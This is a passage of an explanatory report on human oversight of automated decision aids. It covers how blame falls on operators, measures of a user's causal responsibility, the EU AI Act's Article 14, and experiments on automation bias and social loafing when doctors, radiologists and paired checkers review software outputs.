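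One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. An indicator light suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. The operators misread the situation and cut the flow of emergency cooling water. A presidential commission called their actions the major factor that turned the incident into a serious accident, although it also criticised their training and the design of the control room.

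The night nurse on the imagined ward is in a similar position. Investigators would find her name on the free-text note and her login beside the low score, but they would have more trouble finding the meeting where someone decided that the software would not read notes.

Elish worked from a small number of well-known accidents, so her cases cannot show how often blame falls this way. Operators can also deserve some of the blame. The nurse could have read the time beside the breathing rate, and nobody would have a reason to check it under a theory in which she bore no blame.

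### Measuring the user's share

In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, have tried to quantify how much a user contributes. They separate role responsibility, the duties an organisation gives someone, from causal responsibility, the difference that person actually makes to outcomes, and measure only causal responsibility.

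The measure uses entropy, which expresses in bits how uncertain an outcome is. If each possible value x of a variable X has probability p(x), its entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

Let Y be the software's output and X the user's action. When the software sorts cases into categories and the user makes the final decision, the user's responsibility is

H(X | Y) / H(X) = [H(X, Y) − H(Y)] / H(X).

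H(X | Y) is the uncertainty about the user's action that remains once the output is known, and H(X, Y) is the joint entropy of the action and the output. The ratio is 1 if the user's actions are independent of the output, and 0 if the output completely determines them.

Suppose the software flags 20 of 100 patients, and a nurse calls a doctor for exactly those 20. The software flags a patient with probability 0.2, so

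H(Y) = −0.2 log₂ 0.2 − 0.8 log₂ 0.8 ≈ 0.722 bits.

The nurse also calls with probability 0.2, so H(X) is 0.722 as well. Only two combinations occur, a flag with a call and no flag with no call, so H(X, Y) is also 0.722. Her responsibility is (0.722 − 0.722) / 0.722 = 0, because anyone who has seen the software's output can predict whether she will call.

Suppose a second nurse calls a doctor for 15 of the 20 flagged patients and for 5 of the other 80. H(X) and H(Y) stay the same, but H(X, Y) rises to about 1.154 bits. Her responsibility is (1.154 − 0.722) / 0.722, about 0.6, although she disagreed with the software in only 10 of the 100 cases.

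The measure reflects how much a person influences decisions, not how carefully they make them. A nurse who examined all 100 patients and found the software right every time would score 0, the same as a nurse who accepted every recommendation without checking. A nurse who decided by tossing a coin would score 1. The measure also describes an average over many cases in a stable system, so it cannot establish who was responsible for a single death. But a score near zero does show that the human check is changing almost nothing. If a nurse, a junior doctor and a consultant all follow the software every time, each has a measured responsibility of zero, even though all three signed the record.

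Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, compared the measure with real behaviour. Sixty students decided whether rectangles of different lengths represented sound or defective factory items. A coloured square showed how an automated aid had classified each item. The weaker aid classified 69% of items correctly and the stronger aid 87%. The researchers set the task's difficulty so that students working alone could match one of these accuracy levels.

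The measure of performance was sensitivity, which is higher the more reliably someone separates defective items from sound ones. The weaker level was 1.0 and the stronger 2.3.

| Student | Aid | Responsibility with ideal use of the aid | Measured responsibility | Sensitivity of student and aid together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | Weaker | 69% | 77% | 1.1 |
| Weaker | Stronger | 12% | 46% | 2.0 |
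| Stronger | Weaker | 87% | 85% | 2.1 |
| Stronger | Stronger | 47% | 60% | 2.6 |

The weaker students took on nearly four times as much responsibility as they should have when they had the stronger aid. The students and the aid together had a sensitivity of 2.0, while the aid alone had 2.3, so the students would have done better by obeying it. They overestimated their ability compared with the aid's. The students and the aid together did better than the better of the two alone only when both were equally good.

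The participants were mostly engineering students doing a simple task for small rewards, and the aid had no hidden fault for them to find. The experiment is still evidence against the idea that more human influence always makes a decision safer.

### Does blame reward checking or agreement?

Fear of blame could encourage professionals either to check the software or to agree with it. Two sets of experiments from 2026 are relevant to this question.

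Researchers from Brown University, Seton Hall University School of Law and Penn State gave 282 mock jurors a hypothetical malpractice case in which a radiologist had missed an abnormality that an AI had flagged. Nearly 75% of jurors faulted the radiologist when the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the result.

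The radiologist made the same mistake and disagreed with the AI in both versions. Jurors were more lenient when they knew that the radiologist had first read the scan without the AI, which gives radiologists a reason to check scans themselves. But more than half still faulted the radiologist who read the scan twice. A radiologist who accepted the correct flag would not have faced this lawsuit, so anyone who is unsure about a flag still has a reason to agree with it.

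The experiment did not test what happens when the AI and the radiologist both miss the abnormality, which is the case that matters most for shared blindness. AJMC (2026), a healthcare news outlet, notes that nobody knows whether reading twice would reduce liability in that case. Michael Bernstein, the study's lead author, told AJMC that a mistaken AI can lead radiologists into errors they would not have made alone. Jurors might forgive them because the software missed the problem too. If so, fear of blame would give radiologists little reason to look for what the software missed.

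Radiologists seem to find it reassuring when software agrees with them. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* describes a survey of 65 radiologists who used software that detects bleeding in the skull. About half said they trusted it when it agreed with their own reading, but only 3.1% trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. The survey measured attitudes, and the radiologists may act differently at work. But someone who trusts the software only when it agrees may gain confidence from it without correcting many mistakes.

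The second set of experiments, reported in *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI* (Choi, Kim, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), tested how members of the public judged hospitals after medical errors that harmed patients. The experiments varied who had made the errors. In the first study, 299 people held the hospital most responsible when AI acted alone (an average rating of 5.80), less when a doctor and AI worked together (5.10), and least when a doctor acted alone (4.67).

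The second study, with 602 people, divided the joint work of doctors and AI into three kinds, which Cambridge Judge Business School explains in an article on the research. In autonomous collaboration, the AI does the main task and the doctor has a limited oversight role. In sequential collaboration, the AI produces an output, which the doctor then reviews or builds on. In interactive collaboration, the doctor makes an independent assessment and combines it with the AI's.

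| Who made the error | Hospital's responsibility | Likelihood of complaint | Likelihood of legal action |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 5.59 | 5.43 | 4.62 |
| Autonomous collaboration | 5.68 | 5.49 | 4.64 |
| Sequential collaboration | 5.38 | 5.20 | 4.34 |
| Interactive collaboration | 4.87 | 4.65 | 4.09 |
| Doctor alone | 4.82 | 4.43 | 3.72 |

Sequential collaboration, which is how most decision support works, did not significantly reduce responsibility, complaints or legal action compared with AI alone. Interactive collaboration reduced responsibility and complaints to about the level for a doctor alone. The evidence that it reduces legal action is weaker, since a difference that large could arise by chance about 7% of the time (p = 0.068).

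Like the mock jurors, these participants responded better to an independent human judgement than to a review of the AI's answer. The Cambridge article suggests that hospitals may benefit from "presenting" AI as part of a collaborative process. But the participants only read a description of the doctor's involvement and could not inspect it, and changing how a hospital describes its process is cheaper than giving doctors time for an independent assessment.

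Choi and colleagues measured only the blame directed at the hospital. That blame fell when a doctor was more involved, but total blame may have fallen too, or some of it may have shifted to the doctor. If it shifted, hospitals would have a reason to adopt the arrangement Elish warns about, in which a visible clinician is placed beside the software whether or not that clinician can catch its mistakes.

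### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes human oversight a legal duty for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. These include some tools that help judges interpret facts and law, some that police use to assess the risk of reoffending, and many medical devices. Under Article 14, developers must design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people who oversee a system must be able to:

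- understand its abilities and limits well enough to notice when it goes wrong
- stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely.

Other parts of the Act require the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This fills some of the gaps in responsibility between developer, buyer and user. A hospital could no longer leave the night nurse to guess which field the software reads, because she would need to understand its limits.

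The duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but the EU has postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and, for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, 2 August 2028.

Being aware of automation bias does little to protect against it. Skitka's students often followed wrong instructions from the aid even though they knew it could err. Article 14 treats over-reliance mainly as a problem between one person and one system, but a consultant who is fully aware of automation bias could still assume that two colleagues had checked the score.

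The Act addresses joint checking in one situation, when a system identifies people at a distance from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must then separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Separate verification is important because it should make the checkers less likely to miss the same errors.

### Can people do the oversight that the law asks of them?

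*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by Ben Green, examines 41 such policies. Green argues that people cannot provide the oversight these policies expect, because they rarely judge an algorithm's quality well and often override it in the wrong cases. The policies then do harm by making faulty algorithms seem acceptable. An agency can buy questionable software, assign an official to oversee it, and blame the official when the software fails.

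Douer and Meyer, researchers in Tel Aviv, warn that organisations may keep people in automated systems only to satisfy regulations, without giving them any real influence over the results. Meyer also reports a fairly consistent finding that a person working with an automated aid does no better than whichever of the two is better alone.

Accuracy is only one reason to keep a human decision-maker. Patients in the interview studies wanted to be able to question and correct an AI's judgement, and a defendant may want the same from a court. If Besio and colleagues are right that an algorithm cannot be accountable, a person has to hear the objection and answer for the decision. A person may also have information that the software lacks, as the nurse did when she saw that her patient was breathing fast. The students in the rectangle experiment, by contrast, had only one kind of evidence to offer.

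These arguments support keeping a human in the decision when that person has independent information, time to use it and the power to change the outcome. A judge who hears that the convictions behind a risk score belong to someone else, for example, can order a release. A clerk who must approve 200 scores an hour has too little time to check them properly, and an agency that removed the clerk would lose little besides a person to blame for errors. Green's criticism is therefore strongest when an agency relies on a person to catch errors but cannot show that people in that position do catch them.

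Green proposes that an agency should first justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that people can oversee it as planned, rather than let the software decide alone. The public should then be able to review and reject the plan before the agency adopts it. For the sepsis score, the hospital could run a trial in which some patients' breathing rates are out of date, and count how many of these the night staff notice. If they missed too many, the hospital would have to fix the data or give up the software, because telling the nurses to be more careful would not be evidence that they can oversee it. The hospital would also have to repeat the trial from time to time, since staff can fall out of the habit of checking.

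## Experiments with pairs and teams checking automation

Since the 1990s, psychologists have run laboratory experiments in which one or two people supervise an automated aid, often one set up to make a few deliberate mistakes, and the experimenter records what they check or miss. A hospital that planted outdated breathing rates to test its night staff would be running the same kind of experiment. Comparing pairs with people who work alone shows how much safety a second checker adds, and whether it is as much as the joint-miss formula predicts for two independent people.

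### A pilot and a co-pilot

The baseline comes from Skitka's experiment with students working alone. Students with an automated aid missed, on average, 2.44 of the six events that it failed to announce, while students without an aid missed 0.18. The aid announced 94% of events, but the students who used it guessed on average that it announced only about 81%. They evidently failed to keep watching the gauges even though they doubted the aid.

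The students' sense of responsibility was more closely related to their mistakes. In Skitka's figures, agreement that the aid let them off-load responsibility correlated at 0.44 with omission errors and 0.66 with commission errors. Squaring these shows that about 19% and 44% of the variation in errors went along with the attitude. But the belief that the aid made their responses more accurate correlated almost as strongly, at 0.44 and 0.59. The students may have handed over responsibility or just found the aid useful.

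Skitka's second experiment, also published in a journal as *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000), tested whether a colleague would help. Of 144 students, 48 worked alone and the rest worked in 48 pairs. In each pair, the pilot steered with the joystick and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch the instruments while solving multiplication problems that stood in for navigation and radio work. Skitka told both that they were responsible for monitoring. Over four simulated flights, the aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

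The students made an average of 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, and having a co-pilot made no significant difference to either. If the two members of a pair had each missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events independently, both would have missed only about 0.6 of the same events on average. The co-pilots also had sums to do, but even a distracted second observer should have caught some of what the pilot missed.

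The experiment does not show why they did not, because Skitka counted errors but did not record who looked at which gauge. The pilots may have relaxed because they had help, or the co-pilots may have left the monitoring to the pilots. The published averages also combine solo students with pairs, so they do not show whether pairs did slightly better or worse.

Researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center ran a parallel study with pilots in two-person crews, who also showed automation bias. The study had no comparison group of pilots working alone, so it does not show whether working in a crew reduces the bias.

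### Two operators in a control room

To measure loafing directly, researchers need a record of what each person checks. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016), Cymek, Jahn and Manzey collected such a record at the Technische Universität Berlin. Their 36 participants, all but one of them students, ran a simulated chemical plant. They ordered supplies using mental arithmetic, exchanged coolant between tanks, and supervised an automated system that reported the state of a reaction chamber and proposed an action.

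To verify a report, a participant had to click on two readings, such as the temperature and the pressure. If the participant clicked nothing for five seconds, the next chamber appeared. There were 144 of these trials in about 48 minutes. The researchers said that the system was reliable but not perfect, but it never failed, so the experiment measured how often people checked, not how many faults they found.

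Some participants worked alone, and others met a partner who sat behind a partition and supervised the same system. The researchers told partners that only their joint result would count and that they must not talk. A trial counted as checked by the pair if at least one partner had looked at both readings.

| Who was checking | Trials fully checked, out of 144 |
|---|---|
| One person working alone | 112.28 |
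| One person who believed a partner was also checking | 84.56 |
| Both partners combined | 125.00 |

People with a partner checked about a quarter fewer trials than people working alone. They did not report being less motivated, so they may not have realised that they were doing less. Pairs did better than people working alone, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.18).

If partners skip trials independently, loafing lowers the number that at least one of them checks from about 137 to about 119 of 144. Operators working alone checked an average of 112.28 trials, or 78%, and skipped 22%. Two people working at that rate would both skip about 5% of trials (0.22²). People with partners each checked 59% and skipped 41%, so both would skip about 17%.

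A second person making a full effort should therefore have added about 25 checked trials to the solo operator's 112. The real pairs added about 13, so loafing seems to have removed roughly half of the expected benefit. Cymek and colleagues conclude that loafing can cancel the benefit completely, but their test does not establish this. Pairs left 19 trials unchecked while solo operators left about 32, and an experiment with 36 people could easily fail to confirm a real improvement of that size.

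The pairs also did better than the 119 trials predicted at their own rate, partly because multiplying averages is only an approximation. If one partner checked every trial and the other checked none, they would average 72 trials each and the calculation would predict a joint total of 108, but together they would cover all 144. The real partners may also have checked unequal numbers of trials, or happened to skip different ones.

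The pairs were clearly ahead in the first eight minutes but had almost no lead for most of the remaining time. People working alone checked slightly more as they gained practice, while people with partners checked slightly less. If the same thing happens over weeks on a ward, a hospital that evaluates a new double check in its first few days will overestimate its benefit.

### Adding more checkers

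Engineers add backup parts because independent parts rarely fail together. In a 2004 article about guards at nuclear sites, the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that people differ from parts because they know they have backups. As Cymek and colleagues describe his argument, he supposed that each additional person makes everyone about 15% less reliable. Under that assumption, two or three people together would still be more reliable than one, but a larger crew could be less reliable than one person.

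In a hypothetical example, one checker working alone catches 90% of faults, and each extra colleague lowers everyone's rate by 15 percentage points. If n people each catch a share r of faults, the probability that at least one of them catches a given fault is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

| Number of checkers | Share each person catches | Share that at least one person catches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 75% | 93.8% |
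| 3 | 60% | 93.6% |
| 4 | 45% | 90.8% |
| 5 | 30% | 83.2% |

The third checker adds nothing, and with five the hospital would do better to send four of them home.

This conclusion holds only if effort keeps falling steeply with each added colleague. In the shouting experiment by Latané and colleagues, most of the drop came when participants believed they had just one partner. If six checkers reduced their effort only as much as six shouters did, each would catch about 67% of faults, and if their misses were independent, all six would miss the same fault about once in 700 cases. In Darley and Latané's seizure experiment, by contrast, willingness to help fell so steeply that four extra onlookers did not raise the chance that anyone would help.

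The Berlin experiments used only pairs, so they cannot show which pattern checking follows. Sagan's argument still gives a hospital a reason to measure the effect of a third signature before requiring one.

### Checking one after the other

On the imagined ward, the nurse, the junior doctor and the consultant looked at the score hours apart, and those who looked later could see that colleagues had already passed it. Cymek (2024) tested what happens when people check in sequence in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*. Participants searched for the letter E, ignoring the letter F, in 320 images made to resemble breast X-rays. Only one in ten contained an E. The images were blurred until the participant moved the mouse over them, so Cymek could record how long and how thoroughly each person searched.

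In the first of two experiments, the second inspector could not see what the first had marked, and neither inspector loafed. Solo inspectors found 40% of the targets and pairs found 71%, whereas two inspectors working independently would have found about 64% between them. Pairs also raised more false alarms, an average of 3.0 per pair against 1.6 for a solo inspector.

This is good evidence that a second checker can help, but anyone could have found these targets by looking carefully. Several participants found each E, so most misses were probably lapses of attention, and a second person could find what the first had missed. A second person is likely to add less when neither checker has been taught where to look, as on the ward.

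In Cymek's other experiment, the second inspector saw marks that seemed to come from the first. Cymek had scripted these marks to be correct for three quarters of the images and absent from the last quarter, which contained nine targets.

| Role | Seconds spent per image | Targets found in the last quarter, out of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Solo inspector | 7.6 | 3.21 |
| First inspector | 8.9 | 4.00 |
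| Second inspector | 7.0 | 3.05 |
| Both inspectors combined | 16.0 | 6.06 |

Second inspectors spent significantly less time than first inspectors, but not significantly less than people working alone. The first inspectors may have worked harder than usual because they knew a colleague would see their marks. Pairs again found far more targets than one person.

The script probably made the first inspector's failure easier to notice than it would be in practice, because the marks stopped completely. Second inspectors then searched slightly more of each image. They would get no such warning from a colleague who missed one patient among many correct decisions.

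Cymek and Manzey had found more loafing in 2022, when participants checked chemicals while doing two other tasks. Second checkers who saw the results of a highly reliable first checker verified much less and missed more defects. Those who could not see the results kept up their effort. Cymek suggests that the heavier workload may explain why loafing was stronger there than in the image search. A night nurse with eight patients has a workload more like that of the chemical checkers than that of an inspector with one task. Even with the heavier workload, pairs found more defects than people working alone.

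How good the first checker appears to be also affects the second checker's work. In a proofreading experiment that Cymek describes, second readers spent less time and missed more errors when the first reader had been highly reliable, but not when the first reader had been less reliable. In a simulated search for cracks in metal, the first inspector found only 66% of the flaws. Second inspectors did not reduce their effort, even when the experimenters had described the first inspector as highly experienced.

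These results suggest that people respond more to a colleague's record than to a title. A consultant may therefore be least likely to recheck the work of her most dependable junior, so that junior's rare mistakes would be the most likely to reach the patient.

### A machine as the first checker

People can also work alongside software that has a good record. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked 42 students to find defects in 320 pictures of circuit boards. The students first watched a robot arm called Panda move a camera over real boards as if inspecting them. One group then searched boards that Panda had supposedly marked, while the other searched unmarked boards alone as Panda supposedly inspected a different set. The researchers had scripted Panda's marks to identify 91 of 96 defects and miss five near the end.

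People working alone found an average of 4.23 of those five defects, and people working after the robot found 3.30. Yet both groups searched about the same area for about the same time and felt equally responsible for the task. Cymek and colleagues suggest that participants with the robot kept moving the mouse over the boards but paid less attention to what they saw. If so, a hospital could not conclude from a computer log that a nurse who opened the readings behind a score had checked them.

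The evidence for this is thin because it rests on five defects. The reported p-value is 0.029, but the test statistic (Z = −1.83) corresponds to about 0.07 in a two-sided test, which allows for a difference in either direction.

The robot also improved the overall result. If participants accepted all of its correct marks, they and the robot together found about 98% of the defects (94 of 96), whereas people working alone found about 80%. As with Skitka's aid, anyone who looked only at the total would miss that people had become less likely to catch certain errors.

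The experiment had no human first inspector for comparison, so it cannot show whether people treated the robot as a teammate or relied on it as a tool. *Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams*, by Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues, applies the idea of social loafing to people who follow an AI's recommendations because they are reluctant to analyse them. The paper's argument is conceptual, and the behaviour it describes overlaps heavily with automation bias.

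Experiments with newer AI tools that test people one at a time also do not show what a second person would add. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (2026), for example, participants decided whether faces matched, with an AI's prediction to help them. Their performance fell steeply when the prediction was wrong.

A simple calculation suggests that a second person who sees the same prediction may add less than expected, even without loafing. Suppose that an AI is wrong in 10% of cases. Each of two people makes a mistake in 5% of cases when it is right and in 60% when it is wrong, and they work separately. Each person's overall error rate is

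0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.105, or 10.5%.

If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 1.1% of cases. But they face the AI's mistakes at the same time, so both are wrong in

0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.6² ≈ 0.038, or 3.8%.

Joint errors are more than three times as common, and almost all of them happen when the AI is wrong. The correlation between the two people's errors is about 0.29, even though neither relied on the other.

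### Students and working professionals

Most participants in these experiments were students who had just learned a task and did it for 48 to 90 minutes. The partners in the Berlin experiments were behind partitions and could not talk. Skitka's co-pilots were there to assist the pilot but lacked the habits of an established crew.

Loafing could look milder in the laboratory than it is at work, because participants know that researchers are studying them. In Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?*, Cymek says that the laboratory setting was the main limitation and that loafing needs to be studied in skilled workers. The article also reports the researchers' view that motivation falls much more during long, routine shifts with little feedback. None of the Berlin experiments lasted long enough to test this.

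Working professionals could also be more careful than students. A doctor who misses a sick patient may harm the patient and face a lawsuit, while a student loses nothing by missing a letter E. Doctors can also use their knowledge to recognise an implausible score without checking every input.

Professional culture could change the result in either direction. The Berlin participants had no senior colleague to defer to and could not see whether a partner looked worried, so the experiments provide little evidence about pluralistic ignorance. The experiments also prevented partners from talking to each other, which is the most obvious remedy. A nurse who can tell the doctor that a patient is breathing fast may correct an error that two people checking in silence would both miss.

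Research on mammography offers some evidence from professionals, because two radiologists often read the same scan. In Cymek's review, some studies found that a second reader detects slightly more cancers, while others found no difference or a gain outweighed by false alarms. Those studies did not separate the first reader from the second or measure their effort directly, so they cannot show whether loafing limits the benefit or something else does, such as cancers that both readers find hard to see.

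### Training and individual feedback

Skitka tried several ways to reduce errors in the experiment with pilots and co-pilots. Some students learned only that they could verify the aid's instructions against the gauges, while others learned that they had to. A third group also learned how people over-rely on automation, what omission and commission errors are, and how to avoid them. Half of all the students saw the word "Verify" with every instruction.

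| Training | Commission errors, out of six |
|---|---|
| Students could verify | 3.84 |
| Students must verify | 3.31 |
| Explanation of the errors, plus an instruction to verify | 2.59 |

Training that explained the errors reduced commission errors by about a third compared with the ordinary training. Neither the instruction to verify nor the word on the screen helped significantly by itself. Skitka's earlier students had made errors even though they knew the aid could be wrong, so explaining specifically how people go wrong seems to work better than a general warning.

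No form of training reduced omission errors. A likely reason is that a trained person is prompted to check a wrong instruction but gets no such prompt from a missing alert. The low sepsis score on the imagined ward was closer to a missing alert, since it gave the staff no reason to act. Training might help a nurse question a false alarm but leave her just as likely to overlook a patient the software never flagged. Skitka tested the students straight after training, so the experiment does not show how long the benefit lasts.

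*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) describes two experiments that did include automation failures, and individual feedback had a larger effect on pairs in these experiments. Participants who expected only a joint evaluation with their partner checked less and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Even combined, these pairs did no better than one person. Participants who expected feedback on their own performance after the experiment checked and found failures about as well as people working alone, and their pairs did better than one person.

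A 25% drop in each person's detection rate can erase most of the benefit of adding a partner. Suppose someone working alone finds 80% of failures. Two people who each independently find 80% would together find 96%. If each person's rate fell by 25%, to 60%, they would together find 84%, only slightly more than one person working alone.

The feedback was due after the experiment, so participants could not have learned from it while they worked. Expecting it was enough to produce the effect. This supports Latané and colleagues' explanation of why people shout more quietly in groups, which is that people do less when nobody can tell how much each person contributed.

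Giving clinicians such feedback is harder, because a hospital often does not know which scores were wrong. Airports deal with a similar problem by inserting images of fake weapons into baggage scans. A hospital could likewise plant outdated readings in simulated records and privately tell each clinician which ones they missed. It would also have to count false alarms, since staff who fear missing a planted reading may start to question every score.

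An easier change is to hide the first verdict until the second person has reached their own. Second checkers in the busy chemical-plant experiments kept up their effort when they could not see a colleague's results. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* cites preliminary evidence that people also follow wrong AI advice less often if they decide for themselves before seeing it. On the ward, the junior doctor could record her own estimate of the patient's risk before opening the score or the nurse's assessment. She would need to count the patient's breaths herself, because an estimate based on the previous afternoon's reading would repeat the software's mistake.

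## Experiments with individual doctors and judges

Most experiments with doctors and judges test one person at a time, so they don't measure whether colleagues defer to each other, stay silent or make less effort when they share a task. They do measure how often a professional errs after seeing a wrong output from an automated system. A high error rate limits how much a second person who sees the same output can help.

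### From one person's errors to a group's

Let q be the share of professionals who get a particular case wrong after seeing the system's output. Two of them who work separately will both get it wrong with probability q². Over many cases, their joint error rate is

average of q² = (average of q)² + variance of q.

The average error rate of individual professionals does not determine how often two reviewers will both err. Suppose professionals err on half of a system's wrong outputs. If every wrong output misleads half of them, two reviewers will both err on 25% of the wrong outputs. If half of the wrong outputs mislead everybody and the rest mislead nobody, both will err on 50%, and extra reviewers will not help. Unless the reviewers divide the checks between them, their joint error rate cannot be lower than the square of the average rate, because the variance in error rates across outputs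 cannot be negative.

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, found high error rates among 120 Australian medical students near the end of their degrees. Each student prescribed for nine invented patients, and each patient's list included one medicine that was dangerous for them. The software gave correct alerts for three patients and no alerts for another three. For the remaining three, it failed to flag the dangerous medicine and warned against a safe one.

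Without alerts, the students missed the dangerous medicine in 49% of scenarios. Correct alerts cut this to 8%, and wrong ones raised it to 78%. False alerts also led students to withhold a safe medicine in 64% of scenarios, compared with 7% without alerts. The students knew the alerts were occasionally wrong and had instructions to check a built-in drug reference. Neither interruptions nor more complex cases made a significant difference.

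Qualified doctors follow wrong advice too. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating presented as coming from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. Nobody rated mammograms without a suggestion, so the drop in accuracy reflects both the help from right suggestions and the harm from wrong ones.

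Squaring and cubing these error rates gives the minimum for two or three people who see the same wrong output.

| Who erred, and how | One person | Both of two, at least | All of three, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who missed a dangerous medicine | 78% | 61% | 47% |
| Students who withheld a safe medicine | 64% | 41% | 27% |
| Inexperienced radiologists | 80% | 64% | 52% |
| Very experienced radiologists | 55% | 30% | 16% |

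When the suggestion is wrong, three very experienced radiologists could all err about as often as one errs when the suggestion is right (18%). But mammogram ratings have several categories, so two radiologists can be wrong in different ways, and their disagreement might alert them to a problem. The students had no such clue, because everyone who missed the dangerous medicine did the same thing.

### Doctors who saw evidence against the AI

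Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether doctors stop trusting a faulty system after seeing what happens to patients. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports two experiments, with 105 physicians in the first and 118 in the second.

Each physician treated 60 invented patients with a fictitious disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

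In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug. The physicians then rated the drug's effectiveness for each label from 0 to 100. The researchers defined the correct rating as the difference between the two recovery rates.

| Drug and label | Share of patients given the drug | Average rating | Correct rating |
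|---|---|---|---|
| Useful drug, high sensitivity | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Useful drug, low sensitivity | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug, high sensitivity | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Useless drug, low sensitivity | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians' choices made the labels look right. In the first experiment, they gave the drug to about 27 of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive and 17 of the 30 labelled less sensitive. At the programmed recovery rates, about 19 patients in the first group would recover and 14 in the second. This gap arose entirely because the physicians withheld a useful drug from more patients in the second group, but a physician who remembered only the recoveries would have thought that the AI was right. To see the fault, a physician had to compare the treated patients in each group, who recovered at the same rate of 70%.

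In the second experiment, the physicians left about 25 patients untreated, and about 18 of those would have recovered. This was plenty of evidence that patients did not need the drug.

Vinas and colleagues suggest three reasons why the physicians did not learn from the results. Automation bias may have led them to accept the label by default. They may also have used the drug mainly where they expected it to work, and so collected one-sided evidence. Third, people tend to conclude that a treatment works when it is given often and recoveries often follow. Physicians who gave the useless drug more often did rate it as more effective, with correlations of 0.23 for the high-sensitivity label and 0.57 for the other. The study's design could not separate these explanations.

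Part of the overrating may come from the question. The ratings of 69.5 and 67.6 are close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Some physicians may have reported that figure without subtracting the recovery rate without the drug from it. This would not explain why they rated the drug lower for patients with the other label.

The researchers excluded participants who failed attention checks, but relied on their word that they were doctors. In the first experiment, neither physicians' attitudes to AI nor their perception of the system's reliability significantly predicted how often they gave the drug. Every participant saw labels from an AI, so the experiments do not show whether labels from a colleague would have had less influence. In an earlier study by the same team, internet users made similar mistakes with labels that the researchers had not explicitly attributed to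 an AI.

Pooling the physicians' impressions would probably not have exposed the fault, because most of them had seen more recoveries under the high-sensitivity label. But averaging also hides disagreement. In the first experiment, the average gap between a physician's two ratings was 0.70 times the standard deviation of those gaps. If the gaps followed a bell curve, about 24% of physicians rated the drug no higher for the high-sensitivity label. A random group of three would then have a 56% chance of including at least one such physician. Experiments on people working alone cannot show whether that physician would speak up or persuade the others.

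### Pathologists who moved towards the AI

The physicians had to choose between giving a drug and withholding it. When experts estimate a number instead, advice can move their estimate partway toward the advised number, an effect called anchoring.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with estimates from a working AI, which was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second countdown.

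The AI improved the estimates overall. The average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

To count automation bias, the researchers used a threshold of 25% tumour cells, the minimum needed for one kind of DNA test. They counted each case in which an expert's first estimate was on the correct side of the threshold, but the expert switched to the wrong side after seeing an AI estimate that was also on the wrong side. This happened in 38 of 560 assessments, or 7%. In 29 others, experts corrected a wrong first estimate after seeing a correct one from the AI. When experts switched to the AI's side of the threshold, they therefore went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right, even though the average error fell.

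The 7% is a share of all 560 assessments, including many in which the AI was right, so it does not measure how often wrong advice misleads an expert. The experts never repeated the task without the AI, so the 7% could also include estimates that would have crossed the threshold anyway through ordinary inconsistency.

Time pressure did not change how often these errors occurred. There were 19 in 280 assessments both with and without the countdown. Their average size rose from 19.4 to 27.8 percentage points under time pressure, but the researchers did not test this difference because they had so few cases, and the errors varied enough for chance to explain it. There is better evidence that time pressure increased reliance on the AI. On a scale from 0 for ignoring the AI to 1 for adopting its estimate, average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 (p = 0.017).

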